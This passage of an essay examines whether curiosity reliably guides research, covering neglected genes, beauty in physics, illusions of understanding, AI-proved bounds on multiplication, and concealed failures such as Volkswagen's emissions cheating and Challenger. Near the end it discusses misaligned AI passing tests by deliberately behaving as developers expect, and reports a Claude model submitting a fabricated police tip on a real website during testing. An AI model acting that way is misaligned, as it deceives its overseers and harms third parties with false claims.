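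If the result holds for research, it is partly good news for people who want to follow curiosity. Their feelings may point them to hard problems that they would otherwise avoid. But it also means that curiosity doesn't tell them whether they can find the answer. In the third experiment, students were less than half as likely to get an answer when the puzzle was hard, yet they were almost equally curious. Liquin tentatively suggests that people imagine what they would learn if they got the answer, and take success for granted. A rough estimate of what a project is worth is:

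expected gain = value of the answer × chance of getting it − cost of the work

At best, curiosity helps with the first term. Researchers need to estimate the other two in some other way.

It is less clear that the result holds for research. The hard task in the first experiment took only eight seconds longer than the easy one, and pressing a key doesn't teach anyone about the question. In research, the difficulty is usually in the problem itself, so it can be a sign that learning will be slow. Liquin expects that effort could affect curiosity in such cases. People may also be poor judges of their own curiosity, so their ratings could miss a real change.

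### Why biologists neglect some genes

Biologists study a small share of human genes very heavily and know little about many others. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature after two decades of intensive research. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers each gene would have. They used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of the genes and their products, such as a gene's length and the amount of protein made from it. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, and predictions from only 15 of the features did almost as well.

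All 15 were features that scientists already suspected of making genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods. For example, a protein is easier to detect if cells make a lot of it. History also mattered. The correlation rose to 0.87 when the model also included the number of papers on the matching genes in other species, such as mice and flies. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

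Biologists gave some weight to importance when choosing which genes to study. Stoeger and colleagues used two signs of a gene's importance: whether surveys of the whole genome linked it to a human trait, and whether people rarely carry mutations that disable it. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to have these signs, but they received about 13 times as much attention. Attention need not be proportional to importance, because discoveries about one gene can build on each other, but some of the gaps are hard to defend. For example, *C1orf106* had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody had followed it up until shortly before 2018.

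Stoeger and colleagues did not measure curiosity. Biologists might neglect genes because they aren't interested in them, or because they lack the means to study them despite being curious. Many other causes are possible, including grants, training and the career prospects of young researchers. Brown and Peirson (2018), in *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis*, point out that following up a gene can take years, and that picking the wrong one can badly damage a researcher's career. Even a very curious biologist therefore has a reason to choose a familiar gene.

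*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) narrows down where the neglect happens, using experiments that test thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed their activity in at least one experiment. As a group, these genes had previously been studied about as much as genes in general. But the studies' titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, mostly well-known ones. An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, but that doesn't explain why scientists named the familiar ones.

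The experiments had already found the neglected genes, so these genes were not too hard to detect. Scientists passed over them afterwards. Ease could still explain the neglect, because the next experiments are easier on a familiar gene. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors that other researchers had suggested, and 33 were associated with which genes the scientists named. Among the yes/no factors, the best predictor was whether a well-known catalogue offered a plasmid for the gene. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that lets laboratories work with the gene. But plasmids are also likely to exist because scientists were already interested in the gene, so this result does not show whether ease caused the interest.

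The psychological experiments suggest how both could contribute. Judging by Liquin's results, a missing plasmid would make biologists less likely to choose a gene but no less curious about it. The up-vote experiments suggest that knowing nobody else studies the gene could reduce their curiosity as well. To test this, researchers could show biologists descriptions of unnamed genes, varying the stated tools and number of earlier papers, and ask separately how curious they are about each gene and whether they would work on it.

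### Beauty as a guide to truth

Many physicists have trusted beauty as a guide to true theories, with some famous successes. In 1928, Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that physicists still admire for its elegance. It implied that a positively charged counterpart of the electron existed, and an experimenter found one in 1932.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that trust in beauty has led physics astray. For decades, many physicists expected to find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, a family of theories that gives every known particle a partner. They liked its symmetry and its potential to remove the need for some numbers in their theories to have suspiciously exact values. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, had found none of these partners by the time she wrote. Hossenfelder objects that physicists treated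 their sense of beauty as evidence about nature, even though nature need not match it.

The philosopher James McAllister gives a more favourable account in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996). He argues that when theories with a certain feature keep succeeding, scientists come to find that feature beautiful and look for it in new theories. Their taste is then a rough summary of what has worked, which would make it a sensible guide as long as new successful theories resemble earlier ones. It fails when a successful theory has to be different. Astronomers had built their models of the planets from circles for some two thousand years, and Johannes Kepler's ellipses offended that taste but fitted the observations.

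These two views can be reconciled. If taste comes from past success, it needs new results to correct it. Hossenfelder's examples come from a part of physics where decisive experiments take decades and cost billions, so a mistaken taste can last a whole career. Safety researchers who study systems that don't exist yet have a similar problem, since they may wait years to learn whether an elegant idea was right.

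Famous cases can't show how reliable beauty is. Kepler also had an elegant theory in which five regular solids, nested inside one another, set the distances between the planets. It was wrong, and few people now remember it. To know whether beauty is evidence of truth, we would need to compare how often true and false theories looked beautiful to the scientists of their time. Scientists publish and teach true theories far more, so people mostly remember the beautiful theories that were true and overestimate how reliable beauty is.

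### Explanations that feel complete

A feeling of understanding can also stop people from being curious when they still have something to learn. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that this satisfying feeling is poor evidence that an explanation is true. Trout attributed much of it to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one could have predicted an outcome once one knows it. Both biases can make a false explanation as satisfying as a true one.

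C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) explains why this feeling is so influential. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some sign that they have thought about a subject enough. Nguyen suggests that a sense of clarity often serves as that sign. This usually saves time, but anything that produces the feeling too early will end the inquiry too early. A conspiracy theory can do this by neatly explaining every event, and an official score can do it by turning a complicated question about quality into an easily compared number.

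This is one reason curiosity misses some gaps in understanding. Yudkowsky's advice in the ambulance story, to notice when an explanation feels forced, can't help someone whose wrong explanation feels natural. In interpretability, for example, a researcher might find a part of a network that responds to deceptive text, label it "deception" and feel that they understand it. If it also responds to fiction and sarcasm, the label is wrong, but a satisfied researcher has little reason to check.

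Ease can affect people's confidence in their knowledge even when it is unrelated to what they know. In Liquin's third experiment, students were more confident that they knew a trivia answer when the puzzle paired with it was easy, even though they knew the pairing was random. Liquin also cites earlier work suggesting that people who can easily look things up on the internet overestimate their own knowledge. But effort had little effect on confidence in Liquin's first two experiments, so the influence of ease is probably weak or depends on the task.

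One remedy is the test that *Zoom In* set for claims about neurons, which is to predict correctly what an edit to the network will change. A feeling of understanding isn't enough to pass it.

### Excitement before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared experts' excitement about research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. The ideas were for research on language models, some written by human experts and some by an AI system. Experts had already rated them from 1 to 10. The team then randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, within the topics each preferred, and the researchers spent 103 hours on average doing the experiments and writing a short paper. A second group of 58 experts rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

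The average excitement rating for the 24 AI-written ideas fell from 5.7 to 3.9. For the 19 human-written ideas it barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.5. Ratings of how well the ideas would work, or had worked, followed the same pattern. The AI system was built on a 2024 model, so the results are a poor guide to the ideas AI can produce now. They are more useful as evidence about the experts, who at first found the AI-written ideas more exciting but later rated them below the human-written ones.

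Experts may have misjudged individual human ideas even though the average rating held steady, because an average can stay the same while the best and worst ideas change places. The ratings before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the AI-written ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Part of this is probably noise, since there were only 43 projects and different people gave the two sets of ratings. Excitement also differs somewhat from curiosity, and a project can disappoint its reviewers and still answer an important question.

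*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in which 25 researchers saw pairs of ideas from published papers and predicted which idea in each pair had worked better. Five researchers with experience of the topic judged each pair, and their majority view was right for 22 of 45 pairs, no better than chance. The experts often chose wrongly when the losing idea was the more mathematically complex one, a bias that resembles some interpretability researchers' taste for elaborate methods.

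The results were partly predictable, since a language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons was right for 29 of the same 45 pairs. But the pairs came from a difficult part of the test, so experts may do better when one idea is clearly bad. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about whether experts can pick out the few best ideas in a field, but they suggest that a promising description is weak evidence of how an experiment will turn out.

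### When ease and elegance are good reasons

The best reply is that researchers should care about ease and elegance, because both can be evidence that a problem can be solved. Suppose solving problem A would be worth 100, and a researcher has a 2% chance of solving it in a year. Solving problem B would be worth 20, but the chance is 30%. The expected gain from a year of work is 2 on A and 6 on B. A researcher who ignored ease and chose A for its importance would have a third of the expected gain.

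Elegance has a similar defence when it means simplicity. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results. A simple theory predicts one of them, while a complicated theory can be adjusted to fit any of them and gives each a 10% chance. If the predicted result occurs, the odds shift tenfold in favour of the simple theory. If another result occurs, the simple theory is ruled out and nobody has to spend years on it. Simple theories are therefore worth testing early. But a simple theory gains this support only by passing the test, so it has none while physicists can't yet do the experiment.

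Popularity can also be a good sign, because other people may have noticed that a problem has become solvable. However, a problem that looks easy to one researcher usually looks easy to others. If there is an 80% chance that somebody else will solve B this year, and their success is independent of the researcher's, then the researcher's work adds only 30% × 20% × 20, or 1.2. If nobody else is working on A, then A is the better choice. People who follow their interest are unlikely to correct for this, since popularity does not make them less curious.

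Beliefs about which topics are easy to study can also be out of date. Stoeger and colleagues found that for 83% of the genes that had never been the subject of a full paper, databases already held information that could help biologists plan experiments. Many of the old obstacles had gone, but biologists had not changed their research habits to match. The fear that a paper on an obscure gene will be poorly received may be out of date too. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones. This may partly reflect which projects succeed, because a biologist who spends years on an obscure gene and finds nothing may never publish.

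Richardson and colleagues built a tool that shows biologists how much earlier work exists on each gene in their results, along with other factors that influence which genes they study. Using an early version, the team noticed *Sfpq*, a gene that nobody had studied for its role in ageing. This gene led them to suspect that long genes become less active as animals age, and they published evidence for this in December 2022. Two other groups published the same finding within the next three months, so the neglected gene had led to a real discovery, but biologists would soon have made it anyway.

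## One person's ignorance and the field's ignorance

The biologists who followed up *Sfpq* were not the only ones to make their discovery, and researchers often don't know how much others know about a question that interests them. This is a problem for premise 3 of the argument for following curiosity, which holds that the field lacks whatever understanding the curious person lacks. People feel curious about gaps in their own knowledge, and they have to check whether anyone else has already filled them.

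### Four kinds of gap

An open question is one that nobody can answer yet. Since 1965, engineers have used the fast Fourier transform to split signals into their frequencies. It takes about n log n operations for n samples. According to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, nobody knew for decades whether the log n factor was necessary. OpenAI answered the question in November 2026 by proving that, in the standard model, the minimum number of operations is roughly n times the square root of log n.

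A private gap is a question the researcher can't answer but somebody else can. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that, according to The Decoder, catalogues around 1,000 problems, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems the site listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published.

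A mistaken certainty is something that people in a field think they know or understand but don't. Until October 2026, most experts wrongly thought they knew the fewest steps a computer needs to multiply two large numbers.

An unimagined question is one that nobody has thought of. Bill Gasarch gives a historical example in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity that draws on a book by David Richeson. People tried for about two thousand years to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. For much of that time they were sure it was impossible, but they had no proof and no idea what a proof of impossibility would look like. Nobody can give a present-day example, because naming the question would require having thought of it.

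Gasarch had a similar experience in 2026. OpenAI had found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected that someone would soon improve on this or that, if no one did for a long time, he would come to believe 2.25 was the best possible. He hadn't considered that someone might prove it was ("It never occurred to me"), but OpenAI then did. This was only his own blind spot, since other computer scientists have long tried to prove limits of this kind.

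A gap in someone's knowledge feels the same to them whether or not others in the field already know the answer, so they can't use curiosity alone to identify open questions. People tend not to be curious about things they are wrongly certain of, because they think they already have the answer, and they can't be curious about a question they have never thought of. Confusion may help a little with such questions, because it can come before anyone has a precise question to ask. For example, Garrabrant and Demski felt that the usual concepts of agency didn't fit agents that are part of their world.

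### Overestimating what one understands

Waytz (2017) suggests in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that most people would say they understand how a refrigerator works, but few could explain it step by step. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this illusion in 2002. In their study, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a detailed explanation of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain.

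People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the effect can't be due only to a general modesty brought on by the hard work of writing an explanation. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the effect again in three studies with 607 people.

According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely reason people overestimate their understanding is that they confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. AI researchers could easily make this mistake. Someone who reliably gets good results from a training method they use every day may feel that they understand why it works.

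Other researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it may affect scientific thinking too. There is less direct evidence for this, but *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example. In the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which was most likely: at least one six from 6 dice, at least two from 12, or at least three from 18. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first (the chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%). But his verbal explanation of why this had to be so was wrong, and would have given wrong answers to slightly different problems. Because the explanation agreed with his correct calculation, the result could not have surprised him.

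People also feel that they understand something better when they know that others understand it. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of rock that glows. Some people read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, and others read that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither group saw an explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding higher. This didn't happen when people were told that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so people seem to count knowledge as partly their own if they could look it up.

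This is often harmless, because people who need the explanation can read it. It becomes a problem if the explanation doesn't exist. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a related illusion, in which people admit that they don't fully understand something but assume that the best experts do. If everyone in a field assumes that someone else understands, they can all be missing the same explanation without anyone becoming curious about it.

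People become curious when they learn that they have a gap in their knowledge. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with about 500 people each. Participants answered 18 questions about elephant conservation in Botswana, then chose which of six chapters on it to read. Half of them first saw a score for how much they already knew about each chapter's topic. If the score was 33% or 67%, they were more likely to read the chapter than people who saw no score. In the second experiment, where people knew they would be tested again, those who saw these scores also learned more. The paper also describes ten experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues in which people who were confident in their answer became more curious about the right one when they heard that theirs was wrong.

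In all these experiments, the researchers already had the answers, but nobody can score a whole field's answers to a question that no one has solved. Asking scientists to write out a mechanism step by step is more practical, because they can see for themselves which steps are missing. This doesn't always work, since Newton wrote out a mistaken explanation and was apparently satisfied with it.

### Feeling close to an answer

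People's curiosity also depends on how close they think they are to an answer. In 2019 Shirlene Wade and Celeste Kidd asked people trivia questions and found that they were more curious about the answer when they believed their guess was nearly right. What people thought they knew predicted their curiosity better than what they actually knew.

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect with pictures. They showed 100 people 60 blurred images of things like animals and furniture, and asked whether they knew what each one was. People then made a guess and rated from 1 to 6 how close they thought it was and how curious they were. They were slightly more curious when they thought they were close, by about a quarter of a point from the lowest closeness rating to the highest. People who said they didn't know what the image showed were also slightly more curious than people who said they did.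 This fits the idea that curiosity responds to ignorance, but not the inverted U found with trivia questions, where people with no idea of the answer are less curious.

People can feel close to an answer when they aren't. In the experiments in *Piquing Curiosity*, people who could not remember something sometimes had a feeling like déjà vu. When they did, they were more curious, searched their memories for longer, and used more of a limited allowance to see the answer, but they also came up with more wrong answers.

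If these results carry over to research, they weaken premise 3. An answer often feels close because a person has read or heard something like it, and in that case somebody else probably knows it. Curiosity might then draw researchers to questions that others have already answered rather than to open ones. No experiment seems to have tested this on researchers, and the small effect in Chen and colleagues' study suggests that any such bias may be weak. An expert who has solved similar problems may also be right to feel that a solution is near.

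### From a private puzzle to a stated gap

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "specified ignorance" for a gap that scientists have expressly recognised and need to fill before they can learn more. Someone who is puzzled by a question has to check whether it reflects such a gap or only one in their own knowledge. Suppose a newcomer to a field comes across 100 questions they can't answer, and other people have already answered 90 of them. If the newcomer is curious about 30% of each kind, they are curious about 27 answered questions and 3 open ones. So 10% of the questions they are curious about are open, the same share as in the original 100.

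The newcomer can first search the literature. If a search finds nine out of ten existing answers, about 3 private gaps remain alongside the 3 open questions. The newcomer can then ask specialists, who often know things they have never written down. If the specialists can fill two thirds of the remaining private gaps, about three quarters of the questions left are open. AI systems have made searching much easier. GPT-5, for example, found the forgotten solutions to Erdős's problems.

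Researchers can't replace these checks with their own sense of what is well known. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Henry Yuen, an expert on quantum computing, admits that he had not heard of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, until AI helped to disprove it. Searches have limits too, because an answer can be in print without anyone having noticed it. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians found the solution to an old problem in one of OpenAI's own papers, where nobody at the company had seen it.

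The last step is to find a prediction on which specialists disagree. Suppose a safety researcher is puzzled that a chatbot behaves better when it seems to be taking a test. One specialist predicts that the difference will disappear if the researcher suppresses a certain pattern of activity in the network, and another predicts that it won't. At least one of them is missing something, and the experiment will help to show which. The researcher's puzzle is now a stated gap in the field's understanding, which other people can work on even if they don't share the researcher's curiosity.

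Stating gaps has become more useful now that AI systems can work on them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave one of its models about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. OpenAI could only do this because people had already written the problems down.

Specialists who share a mistaken certainty will agree with each other, so looking for disagreement will not expose the mistake. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how complexity theorists were divided over the unique games conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Anyone who asked around would have learned that the question was open. It would have been harder to discover in this way that the experts were wrong about multiplication.

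### The supposed limit on multiplication

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n × log n × log(log n) steps, and conjectured that the best possible was n log n. For numbers with a million binary digits, n² is a trillion and n log n is about 20 million. In 2019 Harvey and van der Hoeven found a method that reached the conjectured limit, described in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

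On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying integers that takes about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a tiny positive number, originally 2^(−182). The improvement over n log n is far too small to matter on a real computer, but it proves that n log n is not the limit. David Harvey calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), because almost everyone in the field had thought n log n was optimal. He writes that mathematicians had expected most of the other results in the release to be true, but not this one.

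People had been curious about the limit. A few months earlier, Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* had described a proof of it as the "holy grail" of this small field. Harvey and van der Hoeven had pointed out that nobody could even prove that multiplication needs more than some fixed multiple of n steps. The best evidence they knew of was a proof for a restricted version of the problem, in which a program must write each digit of the answer before reading the next digits of the two numbers.

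*Lower Bounds for Multiplication via Network Coding* (2019) offered further support for this belief. It proved that multiplication circuits need at least n log n components, up to a constant factor, if a well-known conjecture about sending data through networks is true. OpenAI's method also works for circuits and beats this bound, so the network conjecture must be false too.

So this mistaken certainty was mild, because experts knew they had no proof. In their published work, they showed much more curiosity about how to prove the limit than about whether it was wrong. Some of them may have looked for a faster method and given up without publishing, so the published record probably understates how many people doubted the limit.

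Several things made the limit easy to believe. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch says he believed in similar limits because many people had tried to beat them and failed. He calls this "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". Taste may also have contributed. According to Communications of the ACM, computer scientists found Schönhage and Strassen's running time, with its extra logarithm, "disturbingly inelegant". They had less reason to dislike n log n, and an exponent like 1 − 2^(−182) is inelegant. But a similar taste served Gasarch well with tables of numbers. He thought DeepMind's exponent of 2.37117 was too ugly to be the best possible and 2.25 was pretty enough, and he was right about both.

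OpenAI's models overturned other beliefs in 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the refutation of a 1999 hypothesis about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. Researchers had derived many other results from that hypothesis. OpenAI also disproved a belief that mathematicians had held for decades about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Still, Harvey's remark about the rest of the October release suggests that mathematicians' shared beliefs are usually right, so a researcher who tried to refute them all would waste most of their time.

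Suppose the experts had thought there was a 5% chance that a faster method existed, and a 10% chance that a specialist would find it within a year if it did. The chance of success in a year would be 0.5%, and few people would spend their careers on that. But Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. At that price, a company can use AI to try to refute thousands of accepted beliefs, even if no one is curious about any of them. This works best in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the proofs, and less well in fields where testing a belief requires a long experiment.

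### What newcomers notice

One reply in defence of premise 3 is that newcomers may be surprised by things that insiders have stopped noticing. A famous example dates from 1960, when the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he thought multiplying two n-digit numbers needed about n² steps. Within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, had proved him wrong. The school method for multiplying two two-digit numbers uses four multiplications. Karatsuba found a way to do it with three and some extra additions, which are much faster. Applied repeatedly, his method multiplies two thousand-digit numbers with fewer than 57,000 small multiplications instead of a million.

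Being new to the problem helped Karatsuba, but it also helped that Kolmogorov had stated his belief as a conjecture that others could try to disprove. And Karatsuba was already a trained mathematician at one of the best universities in the Soviet Union.

A 2023 study by Feng Shi and James Evans provides broader evidence. They analysed tens of millions of research papers and patents, and built a model to predict which topics and which cited journals would appear together. Papers with combinations that were improbable under the model were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. These combinations appeared most often when scientists from one field published a solution for readers in a distant one.

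This supports the idea that outsiders bring something useful, but it isn't direct evidence about their curiosity. Shi and Evans measured how improbable a paper was under a statistical model, not how surprised the scientists were. They also studied only work that had passed review or won a patent, so they couldn't count the outsiders who spent months on a puzzle before learning that insiders had solved it. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance.

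Newcomers lack far more of the field's existing knowledge than experts do, so the answers to most of what puzzles them will be in a textbook. Their surprise is most useful when they ask an expert about it and the expert can't give a good reason for the accepted answer. A short conversation is usually enough to find out whether the expert can, so encouraging newcomers to ask takes little of the field's time.

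### Whether many curious people can cover a field

The other reply is that no single person's curiosity has to be a good guide if many people follow different curiosities. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that scientists who choose their own problems coordinate without a central plan. He compared them to people working on a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece they can fit. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a field does better if its members divide their efforts between rival methods, even if everyone agrees which method is most promising. He showed that scientists who want credit for a discovery may divide themselves up sensibly, because someone using a method with fewer competitors has a better chance of being first.

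Polanyi and Kitcher both make a good case against having everyone work on the same thing. But curiosity spreads researchers across a field only if their tastes differ. Suppose a field has 100 gaps and each researcher picks one to work on. In one version, each researcher is equally likely to pick any gap. In the other, researchers share a taste for 20 of the gaps and pick one of those 90% of the time. The table shows the average number of gaps that nobody works on in each version.

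| Researchers | Gaps nobody works on if tastes differ | Gaps nobody works on if tastes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 71 |
| 300 | 5 | 55 |
| 600 | fewer than 1 | 38 |

If researchers share the same tastes, even 600 of them leave more than a third of the gaps untouched. Real researchers would do somewhat better if they moved away from crowded questions to win credit, as Kitcher suggests. But their curiosity may draw them toward crowded questions, because people tend to be less curious about questions they think are unpopular. Even varied tastes don't help with a gap nobody has imagined.

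The number of people able to work on a gap also matters. OpenAI's multiplication method builds directly on Harvey and van der Hoeven's, which Harvey suspects very few people in the world understand in full detail. He is one of them, and he had not expected a faster method to exist. Because so few people could look for one, and most of the field was convinced that none existed, differences in taste were unlikely to help.

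## Dangerous failures that surprise nobody

The experts' mistake about multiplication lasted for decades because nothing they observed contradicted it. A dangerous fault in an AI system could go unnoticed for the same reason. This is a problem for premise 4 of the argument for following curiosity, that an important gap in understanding will eventually surprise or puzzle somebody.

### What a thousand passes prove

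A concealed failure is a fault in a system whose observed behaviour looks the same as that of a sound system. Bayes' rule shows why such a fault causes no surprise. When a system passes a test:

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × P(pass | fault) / P(pass | no fault)

If faulty and sound systems are equally likely to pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many passes the developer collects.

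Concealment is rarely that perfect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has a fault. A sound system always passes the developer's routine tests, and a faulty one passes each with probability 0.999, independently of the others. After n passes:

P(fault | n passes) = 0.05 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.95)

A thousand passes lower the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1.9%. Starting from the same 5%, one clean result from a different test, which catches 60% of faults and never flags a sound system, lowers it to about 2.1%. So a single test of a new kind can reduce the chance of a fault nearly as much as a thousand of the old kind. The developer is unlikely to feel that anything is missing during the thousand passes, because together they have a surprisal of less than 0.05 bits, compared with 1 bit for heads on a fair coin.

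The assumption that the tests are independent matters a lot. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case where half of the possible faults never show up in routine tests and the other half show up once in a thousand.

| Routine passes | Faulty system passes 99% of tests | Faulty system passes 99.9% of tests | Half of possible faults never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
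| 100 | 1.9% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.0002% | 2.6% |

In the last column, the chance of a fault never falls below about 2.6%. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would estimate it at 0.0002% after 10,000 passes, which is about ten thousand times too low. If the different test catches 60% of the hidden faults too, one clean result from it would lower the true chance from 2.6% to 1.0%.

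AI systems may produce this situation themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may pass their tests by deliberately behaving as they expect. Developers could also examine the system's internal workings, because deceptive and honest behaviour should come from different processes. But the paper judges that current methods for doing this are very far from reliable enough to settle whether a system is being deceptive.

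### Volkswagen's clean laboratory results

A dangerous fault can go unnoticed because it is deliberately concealed, because people get used to its warning signs, or because nobody is looking where it shows. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to look at a clear example of each.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen deliberately concealed a fault in the diesel cars it sold in the United States. Their software detected official laboratory tests and kept the pollution controls working properly until the test was over. On the road, the controls did much less. The cars passed the tests for years, and more tests of the same kind would have given the same result.

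The study that exposed this was meant to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean on the road, not to find cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected American diesels to be clean on the road as well because American limits were stricter, so it paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board.

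The team published its results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept within the limit, so the equipment was probably not at fault. Both Volkswagens met the limit in a California laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a recall, but regulators found it had not fixed the cars. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution already emitted in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths.

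A defender of premise 4 can fairly claim this as a success. A puzzling mismatch in Europe led to road tests, and their surprising results led regulators to investigate. But the surprise came only after somebody had changed the test to answer another question. If the nonprofit had been less optimistic about American diesels, it might not have paid for the study, and the cars could have gone on passing for years.

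### Getting used to a warning

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had first found an O-ring eroded by gas in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no erosion, so this surprised them. They investigated, decided that the rings had enough safety margin, and kept flying.

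In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened next the normalization of deviance. Each time a damaged O-ring came back from a safe flight, engineers and managers accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan argues that they were mostly following NASA's rules, so the habit grew without anyone acting in bad faith.

It was partly reasonable for them to be less surprised each time, because after several cases of erosion, another one was no longer improbable. But they needed to know how likely erosion was to destroy a shuttle, and 24 safe flights are weak evidence about that. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that officials had even treated the damage as reassuring. One ring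 had eroded a third as deep as it would need to before failing, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that erosion "was a clue that something was wrong."

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings, but their managers overruled them. The engineers struggled to prove their point partly because they concentrated on the flights with damage. When the commission later looked at all the flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all 4 with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder. Nobody could see this pattern without including the undamaged flights, which had interested hardly anyone.

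### Logs that nobody read

A fault can also be obvious to anyone who looks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed several cases in which its Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was choosing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages in an automated test. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description.

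Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip was in Anthropic's test logs and in the police records from the start, but the email that should have alerted the police went to spam. Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police in the second week of October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

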